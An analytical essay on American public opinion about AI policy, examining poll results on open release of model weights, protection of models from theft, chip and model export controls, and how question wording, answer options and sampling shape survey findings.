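Both surveys asked whether AI policy should put more weight on keeping powerful AI from America's enemies or on giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. In January 2025, 52% chose keeping it from enemies and 27% chose freedom for developers. In June 2026, the split was 71% to 17%. This does not necessarily mean that opposition to open release grew, because in 2026 the first option also included "maintaining America's strategic advantage". The companies behind the July letter argue that open American models would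 help maintain that advantage, so someone who agreed with them could easily have chosen the first option.

Every percentage on open release comes from opt-in samples and from one organisation, AIPI, which has a position on the answer. In 2023 AIPI described its core mission as being "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI. The figures may still be right, but no pollster with a different outlook has checked them. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that survey results on AI depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask.

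The polls show that more voters opposed than supported open-sourcing powerful models in 2023 and 2024, after reading AIPI's arguments, but they are too old to show what Americans think now. A voter asked about "powerful AI models" in September 2023 was probably thinking of something like that year's ChatGPT, which would look weak today. Open models have since become much more capable, and Americans have had time to see what people do with them, so opinion could have moved either way.

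### Views that might shape an opinion

The letter's argument about concentrated power starts from a belief that many voters share. RMG Research (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters in July 2025 whether AI gives more power to the tech companies that create it or to the individuals who use it, and 59% said the companies while 21% said individuals. But people who distrust powerful companies might want either the companies' models in everyone's hands or the government to stop the companies from releasing anything dangerous. AIPI's May 2024 question included the argument about concentrated power, and only 15% chose release.

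In AIPI's September 2023 survey, 68% of voters thought companies that advocated strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public, while 31% thought they were acting out of self-interest. Some supporters of open release suspect that developers of closed models call for strict rules to hold back competitors.

Voters also support policies that would make open release difficult. In June 2026, AIPI found that 78% preferred requiring companies to build guardrails into their most advanced models, including against making biological weapons, while 8% preferred leaving all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Anyone who has a model's weights can train such guardrails away, so a strict version of this rule could prevent companies from publishing those models. In 2023, AIPI found that 73% wanted AI companies to be liable for harms from the technology they create. Few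 companies would publish a model's weights if they had to pay for harm caused by anyone who used them.

Probably few respondents thought through these consequences. Someone who learned that a guardrail rule would end open release might stop supporting the rule. AIPI's published questions on open source also didn't offer a compromise, such as releasing a model only after it passes safety tests. In the June 2026 survey, 65% preferred required government review before release to voluntary review, so a compromise like this might be more popular than either answer AIPI offered in 2023 and 2024.

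### What the DeepSeek downloads show

Americans seemed much less cautious in January 2025, when their downloads put DeepSeek's app at the top of the rankings that RAND cites. The Chinese company behind the app publishes its models' weights, so people might seem to oppose open models in surveys but embrace them in practice.

But people who download the app don't download the model, which stays on the company's computers, as with ChatGPT. The app could have worked the same way if DeepSeek had kept the weights secret, and many users probably didn't know the weights were public. App store rankings also reflect recent downloads, so an app can reach first place while most Americans ignore it. And people who opposed the model's release could still reasonably try the app, since avoiding it would not undo the release.

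American businesses that run open models on their own machines come closer to choosing openness, because they need the weights to control the models themselves. American Action Forum reports that US businesses and other organisations are adopting open models widely, particularly Chinese ones. But a small number of managers make those decisions, and they may care mostly about price. A manager who is happy to use today's open models could also oppose releasing a far more powerful one, which is closer to what AIPI asked voters about.

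## Do Americans want AI models protected from theft and kept from rivals?

A company that keeps its model's weights private can still lose control of the model's capabilities. Thieves can copy the weights by breaking into the company's computers or getting help from an employee. The company can also legally export its technology unless the government forbids it. Exports include models, the chips needed to train and run them, and access to those chips over the internet.

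A rival can copy much of a model's ability even without its weights, through distillation. In written testimony to Congress, Chan describes this as the systematic use of a more advanced model's outputs to train a less capable one. Criminals and terrorists don't need a copy, because they can misuse a model as ordinary customers. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate, lists scams and cyberattacks among the common kinds of misuse.

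These problems need different remedies. Better security on a developer's computers would not stop distillation or scams run by customers. A ban on chip sales would leave a thief with fewer chips to run a stolen model on, but it would not stop the theft. The ban might also encourage distillation, which Chan says helps Chinese laboratories cope with limited computing power. But pollsters often don't distinguish between these problems, so someone who wants AI kept from America's enemies could have any of them in mind.

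### AIPI's security questions in 2026

In June 2026, AIPI asked likely voters three questions about security. One was about export controls on AI software and hardware for China, Russia and other adversaries, and another was about making developers protect their systems so that foreign governments can't get access to the technology. AIPI gave one argument from supporters and one from critics for each of these two proposals. In the third question, voters chose between keeping AI from America's enemies and giving developers freedom to innovate.

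AIPI had put the same questions in January to 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) gives the results, and its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) lists the districts. The party columns below show the share in favour.

| Question | Survey | For | Against | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
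| Export controls | January, ten districts | 50% | 23% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Export controls | June, national | 64% | 16% | 61% | 59% | 72% |
| Cybersecurity requirements | January, ten districts | 68% | 14% | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Cybersecurity requirements | June, national | 70% | 14% | 65% | 74% | 71% |
| Keeping AI from enemies before freedom for developers | January, ten districts | 69% | 21% | 62% | 65% | 78% |
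| Keeping AI from enemies before freedom for developers | June, national | 71% | 17% | 77% | 63% | 74% |

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) says that Republicans support security and competitiveness measures more than Democrats do. In June this was true of export controls and cybersecurity requirements, but slightly more Democrats than Republicans gave top priority to keeping AI from enemies. Given AIPI's published margin of error, a gap of less than about nine points between the parties could be chance. Only the 11-point gap on export controls was larger than that, and Republican support was also ten points higher in January. So there is decent evidence that the parties differ on export controls, but not on cybersecurity requirements.

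Even the party gap on export controls depends on how respondents are grouped. The detailed tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026) give the same party figures but also divide respondents by 2024 vote. Among Trump voters, 66% supported export controls, compared with 64% of Harris voters. On cybersecurity requirements, the figures were 71% and 70%.

Age made much more difference. Among voters under 35, 49% supported export controls and 53% supported cybersecurity requirements, compared with 73% and 79% of those 65 and over. Older Americans also care more about US leadership in AI, so the same concern for national standing could explain both patterns.

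Support for export controls was 14 points higher in June than in January, although the wording was identical. The ten districts may differ from the country as a whole. Question order could also matter. In the published questionnaires, the export question was the first about AI in January but followed ten others in June, several of them about dangers such as bioweapons. Neither explanation is fully satisfying, because the cybersecurity question came next in both surveys and its results hardly differed.

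### Theft and company security

Pollsters have asked about theft itself only a few times. In the June 2024 poll that AIPI shared with TIME, a majority of voters were worried that China would steal American companies' most powerful models, and a majority wanted stricter security at AI companies. TIME did not report the size of either majority.

Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports more precise figures from AIPI's January 2025 survey, in which 68% supported mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies and 9% opposed them. The question described the standards as protection "from theft by foreign adversaries" and mentioned no drawback.

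AIPI then told the same people that supporters wanted to protect vital systems from adversaries like China, while opponents thought the requirements would deter innovation and make it harder for everyone to access AI. When asked which side they agreed with, 64% chose the supporters and 15% chose the opponents. Hearing that the requirements could limit the public's access to AI seems to have changed few minds. But people had just told AIPI that they supported the policy, and many would be reluctant to reverse themselves so soon.

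Morning Consult polled 2,076 registered voters in February 2025 for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that lobbies on AI policy. It asked whether President Biden had done enough about "China's theft of and access to advanced U.S. technology". About half disagreed and 30% agreed. Many people probably answered according to what they thought of Biden rather than of the theft, and those who doubted that China was stealing anything had no way to say so.

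Voters answered these questions without being told what a thief would take. They may have pictured stolen blueprints or customer records, so their answers are better evidence of a general wish for security than of a view about model weights.

### Exports of models and chips

Support for banning model exports barely changed between May 2024 and January 2025. In May, AIPI found that 64% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to China and other potential adversaries, while 13% did not. TIME reported 63% to 14% in June, and AIPI found 63% to 15% in January. In the May survey, 61% also wanted to restrict Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power from firms such as Google and Amazon, with support at 76% among Republicans and 49% among Democrats.

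AIPI favours strict rules, but a poll for the technology industry got nearly the same result. In Morning Consult's November 2024 survey for TechNet, 62% of adults supported banning the export of AI products to hostile foreign countries, Axios reported. "Hostile" is a loaded word because few people want to sell anything important to a hostile country. Public First also found that a majority supported restricting exports of advanced AI technology. AIPI's influence is therefore less of a concern on exports than on theft and company security, where it paid for most of the polls.

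Chip exports became more contentious in December 2025, when President Trump allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H200 chip to China. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) described the chip as at least a generation ahead of China's best.

The strongest sample comes from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026), which draws on two surveys of about 1,000 adults each from a probability panel. It found that 69% would prohibit US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. Only 34% wanted broad reductions in trade with China, and 72% supported a deal to lower tariffs in return for Chinese purchases of American farm goods, so hostility to trade doesn't fully explain the result. However, the question about sales covered high-tech products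 in general, and the word "sensitive" strongly implies that selling them would be risky.

YouGov interviewed 1,000 registered voters in early May for American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. The voters heard that the United States was far ahead in AI chips, then heard one argument for selling them to China and one against, and chose a side. YouGov then offered everyone a compromise, selling only chips a year or two behind the best. With that option available, 58% wanted to ban all sales, 33% chose the compromise and 9% would sell the most advanced chips.

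This is one of the better questions on the subject, even though its sponsor had a stake in the answer. People who chose a ban rejected a reasonable alternative. But respondents had no "not sure" option, and the claim that America was far ahead may have made a ban seem less risky. Many Americans think China is ahead, and they might see less point in withholding chips.

American Compass also asked people who opposed some or all chip sales to China for the best argument for their position. Among supporters of a full ban, 44% chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian government, 18% chose China's habit of taking foreign companies' technology and then pushing those companies out, and 17% chose the race for leadership. Apparently, people can want to deny China chips without caring much about winning a race.

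In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,023 likely voters about three bills before Congress (*Export Control Toplines*, 2026). Sixty percent supported the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters add checks and report signs that chips were reaching banned buyers. The MATCH Act would hold companies in allied countries to American rules on selling chipmaking equipment to China, and 63% supported it. It had the widest party gap of the three, with 77% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats in favour. The AI OVERWATCH Act would strengthen congressional oversight of chip exports, and 66% supported it.

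The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) gave voters no arguments against any of these bills. Most had presumably never heard of the bills and were judging each from a one-sentence description that reflected its supporters' view, so the results are weak evidence of how a public debate would go. AIPI's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) quotes the institute's director, Daniel Colson, as saying that voters "consistently place security first" when it competes with commerce. In AIPI's only direct choice about chips, voters preferred restricting sales "when needed to protect U.S. national security" to helping American companies sell more, by 64% to 25%. But the wording of the winning option presupposes that the restriction is needed, which is what the two sides disagree about.

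| Poll | Proposal | For | Against | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, May 2024 | Make exports of powerful models to potential adversaries illegal | 64% | 13% | 60% | 76% |
| TIME (AIPI), June 2024 | The same | 63% | 14% | 59% | 73% |
| Axios (TechNet), November 2024 | Ban exports of AI products to hostile countries | 62% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| AIPI, January 2025 | Make exports of powerful models to potential adversaries illegal | 63% | 15% | 62% | 66% |
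| Morning Consult (ARI), February 2025 | Restrict chip sales to China to stop it developing advanced AI | 72% | 10% | n/a | n/a |
| Chicago Council on Global Affairs, spring 2026 | Prohibit sales of sensitive high-tech products to China | 69% | n/a | 61% | 87% |
| American Compass, May 2026 | Ban all sales of AI chips to China | 58% | 42% | 50% | 67% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Restrict chip sales when security requires it | 64% | 25% | 64% | 66% |

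Republicans supported restrictions at least as much as Democrats did in every poll that reported results by party, even after President Trump, a Republican, had loosened them. American Compass and AIPI didn't mention Trump's decision in their questions, and many Republicans may not have known about it. A question that named him might find less support for restrictions among Republicans and more among Democrats.

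### Distillation and misuse

No pollster appears to have asked Americans about distillation, either before or after the accusations of September 2026. That month, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Similar complaints go back to 2024, when, according to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. ARI held a panel discussion on distillation and weight theft the week before it released its 2025 poll, according to MacKenzie's *Voters Concerned About AI National Security Risks*, but the poll did not mention either by name.

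The results on theft are a poor guide to what people would say about distillation. A company that distils a model may have paid for every answer it used, though the security expert Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted in Just Security, calls distillation theft. Some Americans may also have little sympathy for AI developers who complain of copying. In ARI's poll, 41% of voters wanted the Trump administration to address copyright infringement by AI.

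Pollsters have asked more about misuse, though often in questions that mix it with rivalry between countries. In a May 2026 Morning Consult poll of 750 Republican voters for ARI, 83% were very or somewhat concerned that "foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals, or hostile governments" could exploit advanced AI to cause serious harm. Because the question grouped these threats together, the result doesn't show which of them worried respondents.

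Cicero Institute's *2025 National AI Poll* (2025) found 67% of voters very concerned about criminals using AI to make deceptive material such as impersonations and child pornography, and 65% very concerned about foreign countries using AI to steal their personal information. A foreign government could commit that theft with its own model. In ARI's 2025 poll, 76% thought foreign actors were likely to use AI to harm the United States, which they could also do with their own models. Better protection of American models might therefore do little to prevent the harms these people fear.

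### What people would give up for security

The critics described in AIPI's June 2026 questions warned mostly of harm to AI companies, such as lost competitiveness and expensive compliance. Because Americans have little trust in those companies' leaders, many may be happy for the companies to bear that harm. The critics also said security requirements could slow development, but most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so many would see that as a benefit.

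Support for security measures looks weaker when voters have to choose between them and another way of reaching the same goal. In January 2025 AIPI offered voters two ways to keep America's lead over China. 45% chose export controls and security requirements, 25% chose subsidies and lighter regulation, and 30% were unsure. Some of those who chose subsidies may also have supported export controls, so this doesn't contradict the 63% who wanted to ban model exports. But it suggests that many of that 63% don't hold the view strongly.

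ARI's poll of Republicans came closer to covering a drawback that users would notice. In it, 81% said the government should be able to delay a model's public release if national security experts had found a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. But waiting is an easy choice once experts have found such a threat, and it would be harder to accept a delay for every new model, including the many that turn out to be harmless.

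Respondents take objections seriously when pollsters present them properly. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland asked 1,202 adults to assess arguments for and against having the government test AI used in areas such as healthcare and banking, including for security vulnerabilities. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against the tests convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation.

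A survey experiment could use the same approach to find out how much Americans would give up to protect models from theft. The pollster would explain what weights are and ask everyone whether companies should have to meet strict security standards. One randomly chosen group would hear of no drawbacks. Other groups would hear that new models would reach the public a year later, that subscriptions would cost a fifth more, or that government inspectors would have permanent access to the companies' laboratories. If support stayed near 70% in every group, it would be fair to say that Americans want this protection enough to accept those drawbacks.

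Pollsters would need to ask about distillation separately, because the burden of preventing it falls mostly on ordinary users. Toner points out that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to access, and the same tradeoff applies to keeping out rivals who pose as customers. A pollster could ask whether people would show identification before using the most capable models, or accept a limit on how much they use them, to make the models harder for Chinese companies to copy.

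## How far does changing the wording change the answer?

Support for banning more powerful AI fell from 63% to 21% when AIPI changed the alternative it offered voters. In two randomised experiments, adding an argument to a question moved support by about three points at most. The choices offered in a poll therefore seem to affect results more than the arguments presented, but the evidence for the effect of the choices is weaker.

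The best test of wording is a survey experiment, in which respondents are randomly assigned to one version of a question. Apart from chance, the groups then differ only in what they read, which is never true of separate polls. Some pollsters instead ask the same people every version, which removes differences between samples, but a person's first answer can influence the next.

### One ban, two alternatives

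In June 2026 AIPI described three approaches to AI regulation and asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between them, two at a time. With no regulation, users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. With mandatory standards, developers would have to build in guardrails, including some against bioweapons and AI evading human control. A ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe.

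| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Mandatory standards or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

The description of the ban was the same in both questions except at the end, where "these systems" became "these more powerful models". The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) shows that all 1,007 voters answered both questions, so at least 42% of them chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards.

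All three results are consistent with voters ranking standards first, a ban second and no regulation last, so the fall from 63% to 21% doesn't show that people are easily swayed by wording. But reporting that 63% of voters want to ban more powerful AI would be misleading, because at least two thirds of those people did not choose the ban when standards were also an option.

The AI Policy Institute similarly reads the 63% more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition. Its claim that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached" is less convincing, because none of these three questions mentions a drawback of standards, such as cost or delay. A voter who believes that standards would hold back medical research had to think of that objection without a prompt.

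Support for the ban fell in both parties when the alternative was standards instead of no regulation, from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans. Support for the ban over standards differed more by education than by party. Graduates and non-graduates were equally likely to prefer a ban to no regulation (63%), but only 13% of graduates preferred it to standards, compared with 25% of non-graduates. Graduates may have more faith that regulators can make standards work.

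### The same test with data centres

AIPI repeated the exercise with local data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose not to allow new data centres in their community and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative included guardrails on the AI systems inside, 38% chose not to allow them and 47% chose to allow them. This time the wording of the ban was the same in both questions. All the voters surveyed probably answered both, because AIPI's published results include a note wherever a question went to only some voters, and there is no such note here.

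The 19-point fall was nearly the same in each party, but it was less than half the fall in support for banning more powerful AI. One likely reason is that the guardrails covered safety, security, transparency and help for displaced workers, but not common objections to living near a data centre, such as electricity bills, water and noise.

When people could refuse a local data centre altogether, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans accepted one with guardrails. The AI Policy Institute puts those figures at 72% and 76%, and says voters most clearly oppose data centres without rules. Its higher figures come from a third question, in which the only alternative was a data centre without guardrails, so people who wanted no data centre had no other option but "not sure".

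### Eight questions about oversight

AIPI also asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The table lists these questions first, then three statements that voters could agree or disagree with. The last two columns show support among voters with and without a college degree.

| Question | Form | For | Against | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
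| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | Forced choice | 78% | 8% | 83% | 74% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | Support/oppose | 71% | 13% | 80% | 66% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | Forced choice | 69% | 19% | 75% | 65% |
| Formal review, or light-touch oversight | Forced choice | 68% | 20% | 72% | 65% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | Forced choice | 65% | 22% | 67% | 63% |
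| Formal safety review | Support/oppose | 65% | 19% | 68% | 63% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led | Forced choice | 62% | 24% | 68% | 58% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Support/oppose | 59% | 23% | 65% | 56% |
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | Agree/disagree | 86% | 6% | 87% | 85% |
| Losing control is a serious risk that Congress should address | Agree/disagree | 84% | 7% | 86% | 82% |
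| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | Agree/disagree | 82% | 8% | 85% | 81% |

Most of the first eight questions describe different policies, although the AI Policy Institute calls them "framings". The two about a formal safety review come closest to differing only in wording. One gave voters an argument from each side, then asked whether they supported or opposed the review. The other compared the review to the approval of new drugs and offered light-touch oversight as the alternative. Support was 65% on the first and 68% on the second, a difference small enough to be chance.

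The 12-point gap between government testing and mandatory tests is harder to explain, because the stricter policy was more popular. Support rose from 56% to 72% among Democrats and from 56% to 69% among independents, but only from 65% to 72% among Republicans. Democrats and independents may have been reacting to who would be in charge, since the question about government testing described the federal government, then under President Trump, working with AI companies, while the question about mandatory tests described a bill in Congress. But the mandatory testing question came twenty questions later, after voters had read about bioweapons and loss of control several times, and AIPI's design can't separate the two explanations.

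The AI Policy Institute's methods section describes "split-sample experiments", in which different voters see different framings, but its detailed tables show that the sample was not split, with 1,006 or 1,007 people answering each of the eight questions. People who have already supported several safety measures may keep supporting them to be consistent, or because they have guessed what the pollster is interested in. That would make the results look steadier than if each voter had seen only one version.

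Another proposal, to develop shared safety standards with other countries, got only 55% support, with 26% opposed. It was the only proposal whose critics, as AIPI described them, warned that China would carry on without restrictions. That warning may have lowered support, but the critics also warned about foreign influence over American companies, which some voters may have disliked more.

### What agree/disagree questions add

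The three agree/disagree statements got more support than any of the eight questions about oversight. Part of the reason is surely that agreeing with them commits people to so little. Hardly anyone has a reason to oppose an off switch, and AIPI mentioned no drawbacks or alternatives. Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement, may also have raised the totals.

The figures by education provide a rough check for acquiescence, which is stronger among less educated people. On the eight oversight questions, support averaged 8.5 points higher among graduates than among non-graduates. On the three statements, the gap shrank to about three points. Acquiescence would produce this pattern by raising agreement more among non-graduates. However, groups have less room to differ when more than 80% of everybody agrees, so part of the narrowing would probably have happened anyway.

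Agreeing with a statement can commit people to little, as two AIPI items show. While 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it, only 21% chose a ban on more powerful AI over mandatory standards. So at least 61% agreed with the statement but didn't choose the ban. The two proposals aren't the same, since AI could become more powerful without being smarter than humans, and saying companies "should not" do something is weaker than making it "illegal". Still, quoting the 82% as support for a ban would greatly overstate that support.

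AIPI could measure acquiescence directly by giving half its sample the opposite statement, that companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans without first showing that they can control it. If 82% of one half agreed with the original and 30% of the other half agreed with its opposite, presumably at least 12% of voters would have agreed with whichever statement they were shown.

### The arms race experiment of 2018

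Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment on competition with China in their June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 adults. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. Zhang and Dafoe then randomly assigned each person to one of four groups of about 500.

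The control group read nothing more. The second group read a nationalist article, which argued that the government should invest much more to stay ahead of China and quoted a leaked memo from a National Security Council official. The third group read an article on the risks of war, which warned that the two countries might deploy military systems they could not control and quoted Elon Musk naming competition over AI as the most likely cause of a third world war. The fourth group read an article on common humanity, which repeated the warning about military systems word for word but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking said that AI could be the worst event in civilisation's history but could also do good if people managed it properly.

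All four groups then judged two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table adds up the "strongly" and "somewhat" answers in Zhang and Dafoe's published results.

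| Group | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist article | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks article | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity article | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The articles hardly changed people's answers. Even the nationalist article did not increase support for military investment. The only clear effect came from the article on war risks, which decreased agreement with military investment "by 27%", according to the Center for the Governance of AI.

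The 27% is the fall in an average score, though most readers would take it to mean percentage points. The share who agreed fell by only three points. Zhang and Dafoe scored each answer from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree", and assigned everyone else's average to people who didn't know. The average score was about 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 in the war risks group, which is 27% lower. If they had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or less than 5%. Because the percentage depends on where the scale puts zero, it isn't a useful measure of the size of the effect. It is clearer to say that strong agreement fell by five points and disagreement rose by six.

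Even this modest effect may be partly due to chance. The experiment compared each of three articles with the control group on two statements, making six comparisons. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant result by the usual test would still be about one in four. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* describes a correction for repeated tests in two other parts of the survey, but not for this experiment.

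The common humanity article contained the same warning about uncontrollable weapons and nuclear escalation, but it didn't reduce support for military investment. So the warning alone can't have caused the drop in the war risks group. Musk's talk of a world war may have alarmed people more than Hawking's more hopeful message did, or the war risks group may have been a little more dovish by chance.

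### Wanting to compete and to cooperate

People's views on investing in military AI were almost unrelated to their views on cooperating with China, even though the two policies sound like opposites. Across the whole sample, the correlation between the two answers was −0.05. A correlation of −1 would mean that people who favoured one policy more always favoured the other less, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

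The Center for the Governance of AI adds that 29% of those who agreed with cooperation also agreed with investment. That looks too low, because about 48% of all respondents agreed with investment. If the two answers were nearly unrelated, the share among supporters of cooperation should be close to 48%.

Acquiescence could have hidden some real opposition between the two policies. People who agree with every statement agree with both of these, which raises the correlation, and without them it might have been clearly negative. But many people probably did want both policies, and a person can reasonably support building up an arsenal while negotiating limits on its use.

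The Center for the Governance of AI also suggests that people who read about the risks of war were more likely to see the policies as mutually exclusive. The correlation was −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the control group, according to its appendix. With about 500 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Every group, including the control group, read about an arms race with China and then judged statements that named China. The experiment therefore tested how an extra argument affects people who already have the rivalry in mind, but not how mentioning China affects answers to a poll question that would otherwise leave it out.

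### When other words change

Zhang and Dafoe's survey included two more wording experiments, and neither showed a clear effect. In one, respondents said whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management. About eight in ten agreed overall, and the choice of term made no significant difference. In the other, they said whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate, either with no deadline or within 10, 20 or 50 years. Answers did not differ significantly between the deadlines.

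Support fell when the question described a more capable technology. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about developing AI, 41% were in favour and 22% were opposed. When they asked the same people about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, 31% were in favour and 27% were opposed. The average score fell by 0.24 points, a larger change than the war risks article produced. But the two questions differ in subject as much as in wording, because a person can welcome better translation software without wanting machines that can do nearly everyone's job.

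Arguments can also make a larger difference when a researcher compares two opposing messages. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an experiment in which people who read a text presenting AI as social progress were more supportive of AI than people who read one likening it to Pandora's box. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films had no effect. The experiment doesn't show how much either text would change support compared with reading nothing, and the difference between two opposing messages will usually be larger than the effect of one.

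### The pause question of 2023

In spring 2023, pollsters tested several versions of a question about pausing AI development. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". Sixty-nine percent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 13% opposed it.

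Critics pointed out that the question mentioned only supporters of a pause. YouGov responded with a second poll that split respondents into three groups. Support for a pause was 58% in the group given no background information, 61% in the group told about the letter, and 60% in the group told about both the letter and opposition to it. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, at least among the versions it tried.

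YouGov's 61% is eight points below the 69% it found earlier that month, even though both questions mentioned the letter and its signatories. The results differed more between the two YouGov surveys than they did when the arguments were added or removed. The first poll asked very few questions and the second asked more, so the second may have reached different kinds of people, or similar people may have given their answers more thought.

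Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put its own version of the question to 2,444 adults that April, recruiting them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of giving the number, and that others disagreed. Of the respondents, 51% were in support, 25% were opposed, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

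Rethink Priorities suggested that its poll might have found lower support because its wording was more neutral. YouGov's experiment makes this doubtful, because respondents who heard both sides were about as supportive as the others. The option to be neutral may explain a little of the gap. Among people who took a side, support was 67% in Rethink Priorities' poll and 74% in YouGov's version with both sides, a gap of seven points instead of nine. The rest could come from the sample or from the vaguer word "some".

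Two polls can get quite different results from nearly the same question. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question three months later and found 70% in favour. A gap of less than 15 points between polls with different wording is therefore weak evidence that the wording caused it.

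### How should people say that something is unlikely?

Rethink Priorities also changed how people could express the probability of extinction. YouGov had asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without setting a deadline, and 17% said "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely", a total of 44%. When Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods, 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within the next 10 years and 22% within the next 50.

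Adding a deadline should lower the figure, because extinction within 50 years is less likely than extinction at any time. But Rethink Priorities also used different answer options. Its respondents could choose "slightly likely", and those who did aren't counted in the 9% or the 22%. On YouGov's scale, a person who thought extinction possible but improbable might well have chosen "somewhat likely", which counted towards the 44%. Both changes would tend to lower the figure, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

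The deadline had no clear effect in the 2018 experiment on jobs, where each person saw only one version. Rethink Priorities seems to have asked the same people about both periods, which makes the difference between 10 and 50 years hard to overlook. A person who sees only "within 50 years" may largely ignore the number and answer a vaguer question about whether AI is dangerous. If so, a poll's results would be less precise than its deadline suggests.

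Surveys can also attach numbers to the words. When Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely various problems were, they defined "somewhat likely" as a 60–80% chance and "unlikely" as 5–20%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would then know to choose "unlikely", but without the numbers they could reasonably choose either answer.

When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. AI ranked below all four of the other specific threats. The 22% who thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years could still have thought nuclear war more likely. Depending on which result they cited, a pollster could describe the same people as fairly worried about AI or as barely aware of it.

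Some people might hide their real view because they fear sounding foolish. Rethink Priorities tested for this by asking respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, but only 9% of respondents said they held this view themselves. Embarrassment might explain the gap, but respondents could just as easily have overestimated how worried others are.

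The verb in a question affects the answers, as does the response scale. In April 2023, 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. But only 28% told Rethink Priorities they worried at least "a fair amount" in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI. The second question covered many more harms, so the lower figure suggests that "concerned" often describes a judgement people make when asked, rather than a worry that preoccupies them.

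The largest difference between separate polls came from a question about whether AI would do more good or harm. In the Monmouth poll, 9% expected more good, 41% expected more harm and 46% expected equal amounts. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 48% expected more good, 31% more harm and 19% an even balance. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which might bring hostile robots to mind, while Rethink Priorities let people choose between more degrees of good and harm. People who leaned only slightly one way could say so to Rethink Priorities, but might have chosen "equal" in the Monmouth poll. The extra options can explain why fewer people chose the middle, but not why a much larger share of those who took a side were optimistic.

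### Choosing between whole proposals

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a more elaborate method, a conjoint experiment. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each on AI at work, in policing and in war.

Each proposal aimed for either people's safety or technological innovation, was written by either government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The computer set these three features at random and independently of each other, so the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices. Before each set of comparisons, respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

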